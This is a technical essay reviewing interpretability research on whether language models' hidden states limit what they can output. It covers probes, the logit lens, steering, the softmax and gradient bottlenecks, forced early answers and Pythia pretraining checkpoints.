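If a model could only give answers that were readable in its hidden states, steering should fail wherever every probe fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this in six models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour. Nadaf averaged the last-token states from prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average for prompts without examples, and added the difference to the hidden state on new questions.

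For the reading test, he used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. He counted an answer as readable if its token ranked in the top ten in more than 10% of cases at some layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the answer was not readable. For example, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the right capital 88% of the time after steering at layer 4, but without steering, the right token ranked in the top ten in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

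The two results are compatible because the added vector may change what the 28 layers after layer 4 compute, without containing an answer itself. When Nadaf passed the vectors directly through the output layer, even those that steered the model well mostly produced unrelated tokens.

He then trained a nonlinear probe, with random labels as a control. It could read the answer in five of the ten cases, so the logit lens had missed information that was present. The other five remained unreadable, but most of them are weak evidence that the answer was absent. Three involve object colours, which have so few possible answers that the control probe put the right colour in its top ten at least 88% of the time, leaving the real probe little room to do better. A fourth asks for the first letter of a word, and the scoring accepts that letter anywhere in the output, so a model that just repeated the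 word would pass. Only the fifth, synonyms in a Mistral model, has no obvious problem of this kind.

The scoring may also exaggerate the original gap. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's ordinary output, so a steered model that begins its reply with the right token should pass the reading test there. But after steering, the test found the right capital in at most 7.8% of cases for the base Llama model. One likely reason is that the reading test accepts only a particular first token, while steering counts as a success if the capital appears anywhere in the first five tokens.

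There is reasonable evidence that steering can produce an answer that a linear probe cannot find in the unsteered states, but little evidence that it can produce one that no probe of any kind could find there. In either case, a failed probe at an early layer does not show that the model will be unable to give the answer after the later layers have run.

### What a convincing test would need

A useful test of whether the hidden state caps the output has to make a prediction that could turn out false. Training a linear probe on the last hidden state and checking that it beats the model's one-word answers cannot provide evidence for a cap, because the best linear probe on that state is guaranteed to do at least as well as the model. If the trained probe does worse, the problem is in how it was trained.

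The test would use the same prompt for both measurements. The model sees all the choices and replies with one letter, without sampling. The experimenter scores the letters and probes the hidden state from the same run, at the position where the model produces its reply. A separate condition can let the model reason in writing before it answers. In that condition, the experimenter would probe the hidden state at the end of the question and again just before the answer, and train a second probe to predict the next option mentioned. Comparing the conditions would show whether a limit applies only to a single forward pass.

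The experimenter would then try probes of several strengths, such as PCA, logistic regression and a small neural network, at every layer. If the model's written answers are more accurate than the linear probes but no more accurate than the neural network, the apparent cap was a limit of the linear probes. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that a small probe cannot memorise the labels of a sufficiently large dataset, so high training accuracy must reflect information in the model. The probe could still be using clues in the wording of the answer choices, so the test also needs new questions and a text-only baseline.

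A probe that finds nothing should also be tested on a signal known to be present. Han and colleagues added scaled copies of the right answer's vector to the hidden states. Their probe's accuracy was 97.5% with the vector at full strength and 31.7% at one tenth, compared with 22.1% when they added nothing. In another experiment, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their training loss, so the researchers did not treat the results as evidence that the information was absent. A probe that detects the added vector may still miss the model's own answer, because the model may encode answers in a different direction from the one tested.

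The results for each reader should include the same four categories as the Baichuan reconstruction. To reduce lucky passes, the experimenter could show each question with the choices in four different orders and count the model's written answer as right only if it picks the correct choice every time. Independent blind guesses would pass 0.4% of the time. Even a modest number of questions that the model reliably answers correctly in writing and every reader gets wrong would refute a strict cap for those readers. The experimenter should decide in advance how many such questions are required, as Subhnil and colleagues did with the margin their probe had to clear.

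These comparisons are correlational, so the test also has to change the hidden states. One way is to gradually corrupt the last-token state at a middle layer and measure the accuracy of the probe and of the model's answers at each step. For example, the probe might start at 80% accuracy and the answers at 75%. If corruption lowers the probe to 60% but the answers stay at 75%, the model must be using information that the probe cannot read or that arrives from other positions. If the answers also become less accurate, that supports a cap at that layer, provided that equally large changes in irrelevant directions have little effect.

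The opposite intervention would replace the state with one from a run in which the model had the facts it needed. If output accuracy rises while the weights stay fixed, the original state was part of the limit; otherwise, the problem may lie in later layers or in the wording of the answer. Dai and colleagues did this for failed selections. Their probes could read information about which items belonged in the solution from the original states, but that information had not been enough to produce the correct decision. Replacing those states with clean ones recovered it across a range of layers that varied by model.

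Interventions on the hidden state need their own controls, and a test of the cap has to measure the final answer, because moving a state from just before a word can transfer that word without affecting the conclusion. When Han and colleagues replaced a state just before one candidate's name with a state from just before another's, the model named the second candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% for a state from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. They also tried to steer the final answer directly, which changed none of 400 answers, but they drew no conclusion from this because the method had failed its own check.

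Testing the Baichuan claim also requires predicting output accuracy after fine-tuning from the base model's hidden states. The experimenter would measure the base model's hidden-state accuracy on many tasks, then fine-tune copies on increasing amounts of data until their output accuracy stopped improving. If the pretrained states set the ceiling, output accuracy should level off at or below the base model's hidden-state accuracy, and it should level off higher on tasks where that accuracy was higher. If output accuracy kept rising past the measured hidden-state accuracy, that measurement would not be a ceiling, either because fine-tuning had improved the states or because the probes had underestimated them.

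## Finding where information is lost between hidden state and word

When a probe finds an answer that the model doesn't give, later layers may not have carried the answer to the position where the model replies, the output layer may have given it a low score, or another token may have outscored it. Three measurements on the same questions can narrow down the cause.

The experimenter first trains probes to predict the right answer from the hidden states. If every probe fails, there is no evidence that the states contain the answer. The experimenter then passes the hidden states through the model's own output layer and compares the scores of the candidate answers. If a probe succeeds but the wrong candidate scores higher, the states contain the answer in a form that the output layer doesn't pick up. Finally, the experimenter checks what the model generates. If the right candidate scores higher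 but the model still replies with something else, the cause is a competing token, the decoding rule or the answer format. In the toy model, for example, "the" scored higher than "yes".

### The logit lens

The second measurement uses the logit lens, which Nadaf used to read answers from earlier layers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) traces the method to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist. The logit lens involves no training, so a good result can't come from a probe that learned the task from its labels.

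A bad result from the logit lens is harder to interpret, because training pushes only the last hidden state to fit the output layer, and earlier layers can represent the same answer differently. Suppose the output layer scores "yes" by the first number in the hidden state and "no" by the second. A middle layer represents "yes" as (0, 2) and "no" as (2, 0), and later layers swap the two numbers. The model would answer every question correctly, and so would a probe on the middle layer, but the logit lens at that layer would get every question wrong.

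The lens also usually scores only the first token of each candidate, so it cannot tell "New York" from "New Delhi".

### Who is going to leave?

Lu and colleagues took all three measurements on a question of grammar. In "John told Mary to leave", the person leaving is Mary, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A model that always picks the name nearest to "leave" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. The test set had 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, and half in each language were of the "promised" type.

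To test the model's verbal output, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two names as answers to a question ("Who is understood to leave early?"), then compared the probabilities of two paraphrases of the sentence. They averaged the accuracies of the two tests. For the output layer, they used the logit lens and reported the result from the best layer. For the probe, they trained linear classifiers on five combinations of the hidden states at the two names and the second verb, and reported the best combination at the best layer. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score 50% on each measure.

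| Model | Words | Output layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

In every row, the words do no better than the output layer, which does no better than the probe. But the method makes this order more likely, because the figure for words is an average, the figure for the output layer is the best of all layers, and the figure for the probe is the best of five times as many readings.

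If every reading were an independent coin flip, the best of 16 output-layer readings on 48 sentences would score about 63% in a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B, and the best of 80 probes would score about 68%. The instruct version of that model scored 58.3% and 62.5%, so its row is not evidence of a gap, and the Gemma rows are no more convincing. As with the Baichuan layers, picking the best score inflates results by less than this estimate suggests. The larger Qwen gaps are far too large to be explained by chance.

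The order is also less regular within each language. It fails in eight of the 21 combinations of model and language, although Lu and colleagues count only three. Seven of the eight failures are by one sentence or less.

A probe can also succeed by learning which verbs go with which answer. For example, all eight German "promised" sentences use the same main verb. To test this, the researchers trained the probe only on sentences without a given verb, then tested it on sentences with that verb. In the six smaller models, the best probe's accuracy on "promised" sentences fell by at least 30 points. This weakens the evidence from the widest gap in the study, where Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose the right name in 25.0% of "promised" sentences after the question and the probe was right in 90.3%. Much of the probe's success there probably came from recognising verbs.

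### What instruction tuning changed

Lu and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Words, base | Words, tuned | Probe, base | Probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.4 | 51.0 | 93.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.8 | 77.1 | 98.6 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3 | 51.0 | 81.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 95.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 66.7 |

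They conclude that tuning harmed the use of the information more than the information itself, because the words of Qwen3-0.6B lost 14.1% of their accuracy and the probe lost 11.2%. In percentage points, though, the probe lost more (10.5 against 8.4). Of their accuracy above the 50% chance level, the words lost nearly all and the probe about a quarter. The conclusion therefore depends on how the loss is measured, and it doesn't hold for the Llama models, where tuning mainly lowered the probe's accuracy.

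The gap between hidden-state and output accuracy narrowed in all four Qwen and Llama pairs. In three of them, it narrowed because hidden-state accuracy fell, while output accuracy didn't improve. In the Baichuan study, hidden-state accuracy stayed about level and output accuracy rose. Some of these changes are tiny, since a single sentence changes accuracy by two points.

The researchers also copied hidden states from one sentence into another to see whether this corrected the answer, comparing donor sentences the model had answered correctly with ones it had answered wrongly. In two base models, the correct donors helped most at or near the layer where the probe did best. In two tuned models, they helped most ten layers after the probe's best layer, at layer 26 instead of 16 in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct and at layer 27 instead of 17 in Qwen3-14B Instruct. Tuning may have made the information usable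 only at a later layer, but the experiment tested only one model, Qwen3-0.6B, both before and after tuning.

Steering Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the probe's direction corrected no wrong answers at any strength, so the probe may have detected something the model doesn't use when it answers.

### The case of the perfect probe

Qwen3-14B Instruct seems to be the clearest case. Its probe scored 100%, while the output layer and the words both scored 79.2%. It was also the only model whose best probe on "promised" sentences still worked reasonably well on new verbs, scoring 88.9%.

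At face value, these figures place the loss before the final scores, because the output layer did no better than the words. Either the later layers failed to move the information to the position where the model replies, or they moved it in a form that the output layer doesn't pick up. The figures can't separate these two explanations, because the probe was applied to the names and the second verb, while the lens was applied to the position used for scoring. Lu and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the final decoding step, which they say fails to use information that the output layer can read, but this model's results don't support that.

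However, changing the prompt removes most of the gap. When the researchers presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results, the accuracy of the model's words rose to 91.7% in one format and 93.8% in another. Every word has to pass through the output layer, so in those runs the last hidden state must have held the answer in a form that layer could use. The 79.2% figure for the output layer was therefore an underestimate, and the model's words were about as accurate as the probe was on new verbs.

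Option order may also explain why this model seemed to favour the nearest name. In the paraphrase format, it was right on 95.8% of "told" sentences and 58.3% of "promised" ones. In the published example, option A names the first person in the sentence and option B the second. If the options always came in that order, a preference for option B would look like a preference for the nearest name. When the results were averaged over both orders, the model did slightly better on the "promised" sentences.

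So the best-documented case of a loss inside this model is largely an effect of the prompt. Experimenters should vary the prompt before trying to locate a loss between layers.

### The softmax bottleneck

The output layer computes tens of thousands of token scores from a hidden state of a few thousand numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Zhilin Yang and colleagues described this limit, the "softmax bottleneck", in 2018.

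The scores for many contexts form a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. This matrix is the product of the hidden states, which have D numbers each, and the output layer, which has D numbers per token. Its rank, the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by rescaling and adding, is therefore at most D. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every score in a row, which raises the rank by at most one, so the log-probabilities have a rank of at most D + 1.

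Suppose the vocabulary is "north", "east", "south" and "west", and each hidden state has two numbers. We want these probabilities in four contexts:

| Context | north | east | south | west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The logarithms of these numbers form a matrix of rank 4, but a model with D = 2 can reach rank 3 at most, so no choice of hidden states and output layer can produce this table.

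The model can still get the top word right every time if the four words' vectors are at the compass points, with "north" at (0, 1), "east" at (1, 0), "south" at (0, −1) and "west" at (−1, 0). For the first context, the hidden state (0, 1.634) gives "north" a probability of 0.700, "east" and "west" 0.137 each, and "south" 0.027. The top word has the right probability, but the other three don't. With this layout, the product of the probabilities of "north" and "south" always equals the product of those of "east" and "west". The layout therefore can't produce the target table, which gives "north" 0.7 and the other words 0.1 each, because 0.7 × 0.1 is not equal to 0.1 × 0.1.

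In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that a hidden state with at least two dimensions can make any word the most probable, however large the vocabulary. The words' vectors can be placed at different points on a circle, and the hidden state pointed at the chosen word. Changing the state's length then sets that word's probability anywhere between 1/V and 1, where V is the number of tokens. Greedy decoding could therefore always choose the right word.

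The proof works in two dimensions, but using only two would be impractical. With 50,000 words on a circle of radius 1, a hidden state would need a length of about 127 million for one word to score one point higher than its neighbours. Real models have far more dimensions, so they can spread the word vectors out much better. A trained model could still place a word's vector inside the region enclosed by the others, and that word could then never score highest. Godey and Artzi cite Grivas and colleagues (2022), who rarely found such problems in practice.

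The softmax bottleneck is therefore unlikely to be why a model chooses the wrong one of four answer letters. It matters more for sampling, which draws on the rest of the distribution.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured how far the output layer's rank can be reduced before predictions get worse. They froze several pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on their hidden states, using about 150 million tokens of text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, rose noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, well above that level.

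A bottleneck between hidden state and word may affect smaller models. Godey and colleagues found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in pretraining. The accuracy of Pythia-160M on science questions fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last. In the smallest models, the final layer's hidden states began to point in similar directions at around the same time. The timing fits a bottleneck but doesn't prove that one caused the decline.

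### The gradient bottleneck

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more harm during training. At each position, training computes an error for every token, which is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if it was the correct next token. In the toy model from the first section, with "yes" as the correct token, the errors are −0.755 for "yes", 0.090 for "no" and 0.665 for "the". To reach the earlier layers, these errors have to travel back through the output layer, which multiplies each token's vector by its error and adds up the results:

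−0.755 × (1, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 1) + 0.665 × (1.5, 0) = (0.243, 0.090)

Training then moves the hidden state in the opposite direction. This lowers its first number, which lowers the scores of both "the" and "yes", even though "yes" is correct. The loss still falls, because the score of "the" drops faster. The three errors have been reduced to two numbers, and the earlier layers get no signal to raise the score of "yes".

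A real model compresses tens of thousands of errors into a few thousand numbers. Godey and Artzi measured the part of the error vector that is lost in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, and found it was 95% to 99% as long as the full vector. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the surviving part is still 14% to 31% as long as the full vector. A follow-up, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), reports that a random matrix of the same shape would lose about as much. The loss therefore depends mostly on how narrow the hidden states are compared with the vocabulary.

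To test the effect on training, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models differed only in the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model matched the final loss of the rank-32 model after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster. Average accuracy on six benchmarks also improved with rank, mainly at the low end, from 42.0% at rank 32 to 50.4% at rank 1,024 and 50.8% at rank 4,096. The small gain above rank 1,024 is consistent with the threshold from the frozen models.

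A low-rank output layer restricts both the probabilities a model can express and the error signals that reach its earlier layers during training, so this experiment doesn't show which restriction caused the harm. To separate them, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every sequence repeats one random symbol. The model can express this language easily in principle, because it only has to give the repeated symbol the highest probability. They trained a small model with 576 numbers per hidden state on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning got harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabulary the model failed to learn the language at every learning rate they tried.

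The model also had less training data per symbol when the vocabulary was larger, which may explain some of the failure. The 640,000 training sequences amounted to 625 per symbol for the smallest vocabulary and about five for the largest.

The follow-up provides better evidence. Godey and Artzi added a second output route that copies an earlier token from the text. Errors travel back along this route through a much smaller matrix, with one row per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary token. Models with the extra route learned the repeating language at every vocabulary size, while a standard model reached only 34% accuracy with 512,000 symbols. Copying by position may suit that task, but two other tests suggest that the benefit comes from how errors travel back. When they kept the copying route but stopped its errors from reaching the earlier layers, most of the benefit in ordinary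 pretraining disappeared. The route also didn't help models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than their hidden states.

If this account is right, the output layer limits what the hidden states come to encode during training. That would make hidden-state accuracy improve more slowly, but it can't explain why a finished model fails to output information that a probe can extract from its hidden states.

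### Forcing an answer early

Experimenters can also look for lost information in reasoning models by interrupting their written reasoning. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut the reasoning off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. From each point, they let the model continue freely eight times and counted the problem as recoverable if at least six attempts were correct (seven for models with thinking mode turned off). They also forced the model to answer at once by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" and the start of an answer box.

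They tested Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on 500 mathematics problems. With 10% of the reasoning, between 70% and 82% of the problems were recoverable, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, but only 34% of the forced answers were correct. Forcing failed on 208 of the recoverable problems, which was more than half. The gap was larger for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with 92.4% of problems recoverable and 22.0% of forced answers correct. The gap shrank as the reasoning went on, and for the thinking models it was about five percentage points by the 70% mark.

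Wang and Zhu conclude that the model has the answer early but can't state it on demand, because the forced prompt is unlike the text it would normally produce at that point. Wording does affect forced accuracy, which ranged from 5% to 41% across five prompts when Qwen3-32B was tested on 100 problems. Wang and Zhu also prove that the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the free and forced answers, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of answers. But this bound follows from the definition for any two distributions, so it doesn't explain why these two differ.

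A simpler explanation is that the model has not worked out the answer yet. On the problems where Wang and Zhu measured it, free continuations from the 10% point averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original reasoning, so the model did nearly all of its reasoning after the cut. When the model started again with no earlier reasoning, the most common of its eight answers was correct on 87.6% of solvable problems, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the 10% point. By this measure, the answer would already be "recoverable" before the model had written anything. Replacing 30% of the early reasoning with random tokens lowered the success rate by only 2.8 points. Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded, but it could equally mean that the model barely needed the early reasoning.

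One of their own examples fits this explanation. The problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The successive values are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two steps, as one would expect if the model was stopped partway through the calculation.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, fresh attempts were 14 to 20 points less accurate than a method that used the partial reasoning. The partial reasoning clearly helped, but it may have been useful progress rather than a finished answer.

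A model can also lose an answer after writing it. On 29 problems, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in its reasoning but later replaced it with a wrong one. The most common answer among the early continuations was correct on all 29.

Wang and Zhu used only the models' text and token probabilities. Testing whether the hidden state already contained an answer at the cut would require probing it there and checking whether the probe succeeds on problems where forcing fails. In the puzzles that Han and colleagues used, probes for the final answer were still at chance halfway through the reasoning. Another test would limit the free continuations to 50, 200 or 500 tokens. The forced prompt would be the likely obstacle if 50 tokens were enough to recover most answers. Needing nearly the full remaining length would indicate that the model had not yet solved the problem at the cut.

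## What pretraining adds

If the Baichuan claim is right, a base model's output should express much less than its hidden states encode until post-training begins. Several developers have published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so outsiders can run both tests from the first steps onward.

### Running both tests on saved checkpoints

Pythia, a series of models from the research group EleutherAI, is the most useful for studying the earliest stages of pretraining. All its models read the same data in the same order, and each has 154 public checkpoints: one before any training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 512 comes after roughly 1.1 billion tokens and the last step after 300 billion. OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, trained on far more text, about 4 trillion tokens. Olmo 3 has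 no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so its checkpoints would not show most of what follows.

The experimenter should keep the questions, their wording, the token position and the scoring rule the same at every checkpoint. The experimenter must retrain the probe each time, with the same method and labelled examples, because the direction that encodes a property can move during training. Output accuracy is best measured by comparing the scores of fixed candidate answers, since an early checkpoint can't yet write a usable reply.

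Probe results from a trained model need to be compared with results from the same model before training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave Pythia-6.9B short stories about two people and trained a probe to tell which of them would receive an object. The probe was right 92% of the time on the untrained checkpoint. An untrained network's activations still contain a scrambled copy of the prompt, and a probe can sometimes work out the answer from that.

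Comparisons between checkpoints have two other pitfalls. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a middle checkpoint differs from a finished model in more than the amount of training data. A single checkpoint can also be faulty, and anyone who samples only that one from a stretch of training might report a collapse. When He and colleagues fed the final hidden states of Pythia-1B into output layers from other checkpoints, the loss was 1.93 with the layer from step 102,000, 4.06 with step 116,000, and 1.78 with step 130,000.

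### Subject and verb in Pythia

The main test by He and colleagues uses prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". The model passes if it scores "are" above "is", and guessing would be right half the time. The probe reads the same hidden state as the output layer and predicts whether the subject is singular or plural. Its training and test prompts never share a subject noun, so it can't succeed by memorising words. This design avoids several problems with the Baichuan comparison because the model's scores and the probe's prediction come from the same prompt, position and hidden state, with no sampling.

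In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was close to its ceiling by step 512, while the model's own choice was still at chance. He and colleagues ran a second linear probe on more kinds of sentences, and the figures below are percentages from that probe. In the "simple" prompts, the noun between subject and verb is always singular, so a probe could score well by detecting any plural word. In the "varied" prompts, that noun can also be plural. The relative-clause prompts have the form "The author that admires the senators", followed by "likes" or "like".

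| Model and prompts | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 | Output, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, simple | 60 | 93 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B, varied | 43 | 95 | 49 | 90 | 97 |
| Pythia-1B, simple | 45 | 97 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-1B, varied | 53 | 98 | 48 | 93 | 97 |
| Pythia-1B, relative clause | 56 | 100 | 22 | 55 | 79 |

The probes started near chance, so the first billion tokens of training made the subject's number readable. The output caught up soon afterwards on the first four sets. It is hard to say how soon, because the output had already risen by step 1,000 and Pythia has no public checkpoint between those two points.

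### How the output layer and the hidden states come into line

A probe learns its own direction from labels. The model can only use the difference between two vectors in its output layer:

score of "are" − score of "is" = hidden state · (vector for "are" − vector for "is")

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) for plural subjects and (3, −1) for singular ones, and the output layer has the vectors (0.5, 0) for "are" and (0.6, 0) for "is". "Are" then scores 0.3 lower than "is" in both cases, so the model always picks "is", even though a probe that reads the second number of the hidden state always distinguishes plural from singular. Training can fix this by changing the output layer or the hidden state, and in practice it changes both at once. For example, changing the vector for "are" to (0.5, 0.5) makes "are" score 0.2 higher than "is" for plural subjects and 0.8 lower for singular ones. With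 the original output layer, changing the hidden state for plural subjects to (−3, 1) makes "are" score 0.3 higher for them.

The output layer does change rapidly at about the right time. He et al. tracked every token's vector across 32 checkpoints and found that, in the three Pythia models they studied, the layer reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600. In Pythia-160M, a classifier given only these vectors performed at chance at step 0 but could pick out word categories, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B showed a similar peak 1–3% of the way through its main pretraining phase, but that peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

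One experiment separated changes in the hidden states from changes in the output layer by combining the hidden states of one checkpoint with the output layer of another. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing the output layer of Pythia-1B's step-256 checkpoint with the one from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats. The same replacement at step 512 lowered it by 0.15 nats. Nats are based on the natural logarithm, so a drop of 1.50 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 4.5, and a drop of 0.15 by about 1.2. The early hidden states therefore held information about the next token that their own output layers couldn't use.

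These averages mostly describe languages that are rare in Pythia's training text. English makes up about 97% of that text but only 2.3% of the test tokens. For English, the best replacement layer lowered the loss by only 0.048 nats at step 256 and 0.064 at step 512, and the step-1,000 layer raised the step-256 loss by 0.73 nats. Tokens from the other languages appear rarely in training, so their output vectors may have had too few useful updates.

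A slow output layer can't fully explain the agreement results either. On the step-512 hidden states, even the best output layer from any other intermediate checkpoint scored at chance, so the hidden states themselves had to change before the model could choose the right verb. He and colleagues tested the final output layer separately, and it did help with slightly later hidden states. On those from step 1,000 in Pythia-1B, it raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. But when they rotated that layer to match the step-1,000 output layer as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. Rotation doesn't change how the tokens' vectors are arranged relative to one another, so the gain seems to have come from the final layer's orientation relative to the hidden states.

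They also varied the output layer's learning rate directly, training three 31-million-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens with that rate at a quarter of its normal value, at its normal value and at four times its normal value. The probe here predicted which of four frequency classes the next token would fall into. The gap between the probe and the output was largest at the lowest rate, where it closed by step 2,048 instead of 1,024. After about 270 million tokens, the loss was 2.08 nats lower at the highest rate than at the lowest, but by the end the difference was less than 0.04. This is good evidence that the output layer's learning rate affects when information reaches the output. However, there was only one run per setting, and the output layer held about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

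In all the small models, the output was more accurate than the probe from step 2,048 onward, so the probe's accuracy was not an upper limit on the output's. The model picks a token from its whole vocabulary, which the experimenter then assigns to a class, so its accuracy need not match that of a linear probe for four classes.

### What remains for post-training to express

On the simple prompts, both Pythia models went from chance to perfect accuracy between about 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining, with no post-training. So pretraining teaches expression too, at least in the sense of scoring the right word above a wrong one. The Baichuan results are compatible with this because the base model's option probabilities also improved during pretraining. The claim that post-training teaches expression is more plausible if "expression" means replying to a question in the expected form.

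Comparing the probabilities of two words is a lenient test of a model's output. At the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B scored the right verb above the wrong one in 75% of the relative-clause prompts that resemble the example above, but the right verb was never its most probable next token. "The author that admires the senators" can continue in many ways, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But success on this test is weak evidence of what a model will write.

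Some gaps between the probe and the output lasted until the end of pretraining. On those relative clauses, the probe scored 100% and the output 75%. On choosing the larger of two numbers, the probe scored nearly 100% and the output 63%. The number-comparison result is hard to interpret because the probe already scored 86% on the untrained network, probably by learning a value for each number. The relative-clause gap is more convincing in Pythia-1B, where the probe scored 56% before pretraining. Even there, the probe was trained on labels based on the first noun, while the model had to infer which noun mattered. A model could represent whether each noun is singular or plural without identifying which one governs the verb.

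He and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, so they can't say whether post-training would close these gaps. Someone could test this by fine-tuning the final Pythia checkpoint on ordinary instructions that contain no relative clauses. Suppose the model's output then improved on relative clauses while the probe results stayed level. That would support the Baichuan account far better than a gain on multiple-choice questions, which may only reflect the format.

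### Three phases of effective rank

The agreement test tracks only one property. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied the overall shape of the hidden states in Pythia and OLMo-2. They ran up to 15,000 pieces of web text through each checkpoint, took the last token's hidden state at the last layer, and computed the effective rank from the variances.

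The training loss fell steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It first dropped quickly while the learning rate was still rising, and the models at this stage produced repetitive text with little connection to the prompt. It then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase. In the "compression-seeking" phase that followed, variance became concentrated in fewer directions and the effective rank fell. The pattern appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and also in the middle layers. OLMo-2-7B may have gone through further rounds of expansion and compression late in its much longer training.

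Li and colleagues compared these phases with how closely the Pythia models followed short phrases in their training data. They used a simple predictor that finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training corpus, then looks up what came next. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that run was five tokens or shorter in 89% of cases. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that this predictor and the language model assign to the answers. It rose during the expansion phase, peaked near the end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

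Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, rose mainly during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short phrases during expansion and learn to combine information over longer stretches of text during compression. The timing fits this explanation, but TriviaQA questions are short, and a model may get better at them just from training on more facts. Almost everything about a model changes during training, so two measures that shift at similar times need not be connected. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

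They also built a toy model to explain the phases, with linear hidden states and an output layer. It went through all three phases only if some tokens were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Real language models meet both conditions. In the toy model, the common tokens separated first, and the rare ones later had to share directions already in use.

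They show mathematically that each direction's strength grows in proportion to its current size. Compression also requires stronger directions to grow by a larger percentage than weaker ones, which happened in the simulation but doesn't follow from the proportionality. If two directions have strengths 2 and 1 and both double, their shares of the variance stay the same, and so does the effective rank.

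### The same measure through post-training

Li and colleagues then tracked effective rank in Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

They link the rise during SFT to overfitting, using a separate experiment on OLMo-2-1B. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a set of human-preferred chat responses. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on new Anthropic-HH examples, but their loss on another chat dataset, AlpacaFarm, stopped improving or rose slightly. The researchers also fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge the two copies against each other. With more pretraining, the Anthropic-HH copy's win rate fell from 14% to 9%. The Anthropic-HH copy might have gotten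 worse, but the AlpacaFarm copy may just have improved more, since the test questions suited its training data. The experiment varied the amount of pretraining, so it doesn't show that a higher effective rank caused either result.

The RLVR test used AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 512 samples per problem. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the final model did better at pass@16 than the DPO model it started from, but at pass@256 it did worse than both the DPO model and earlier RLVR checkpoints.

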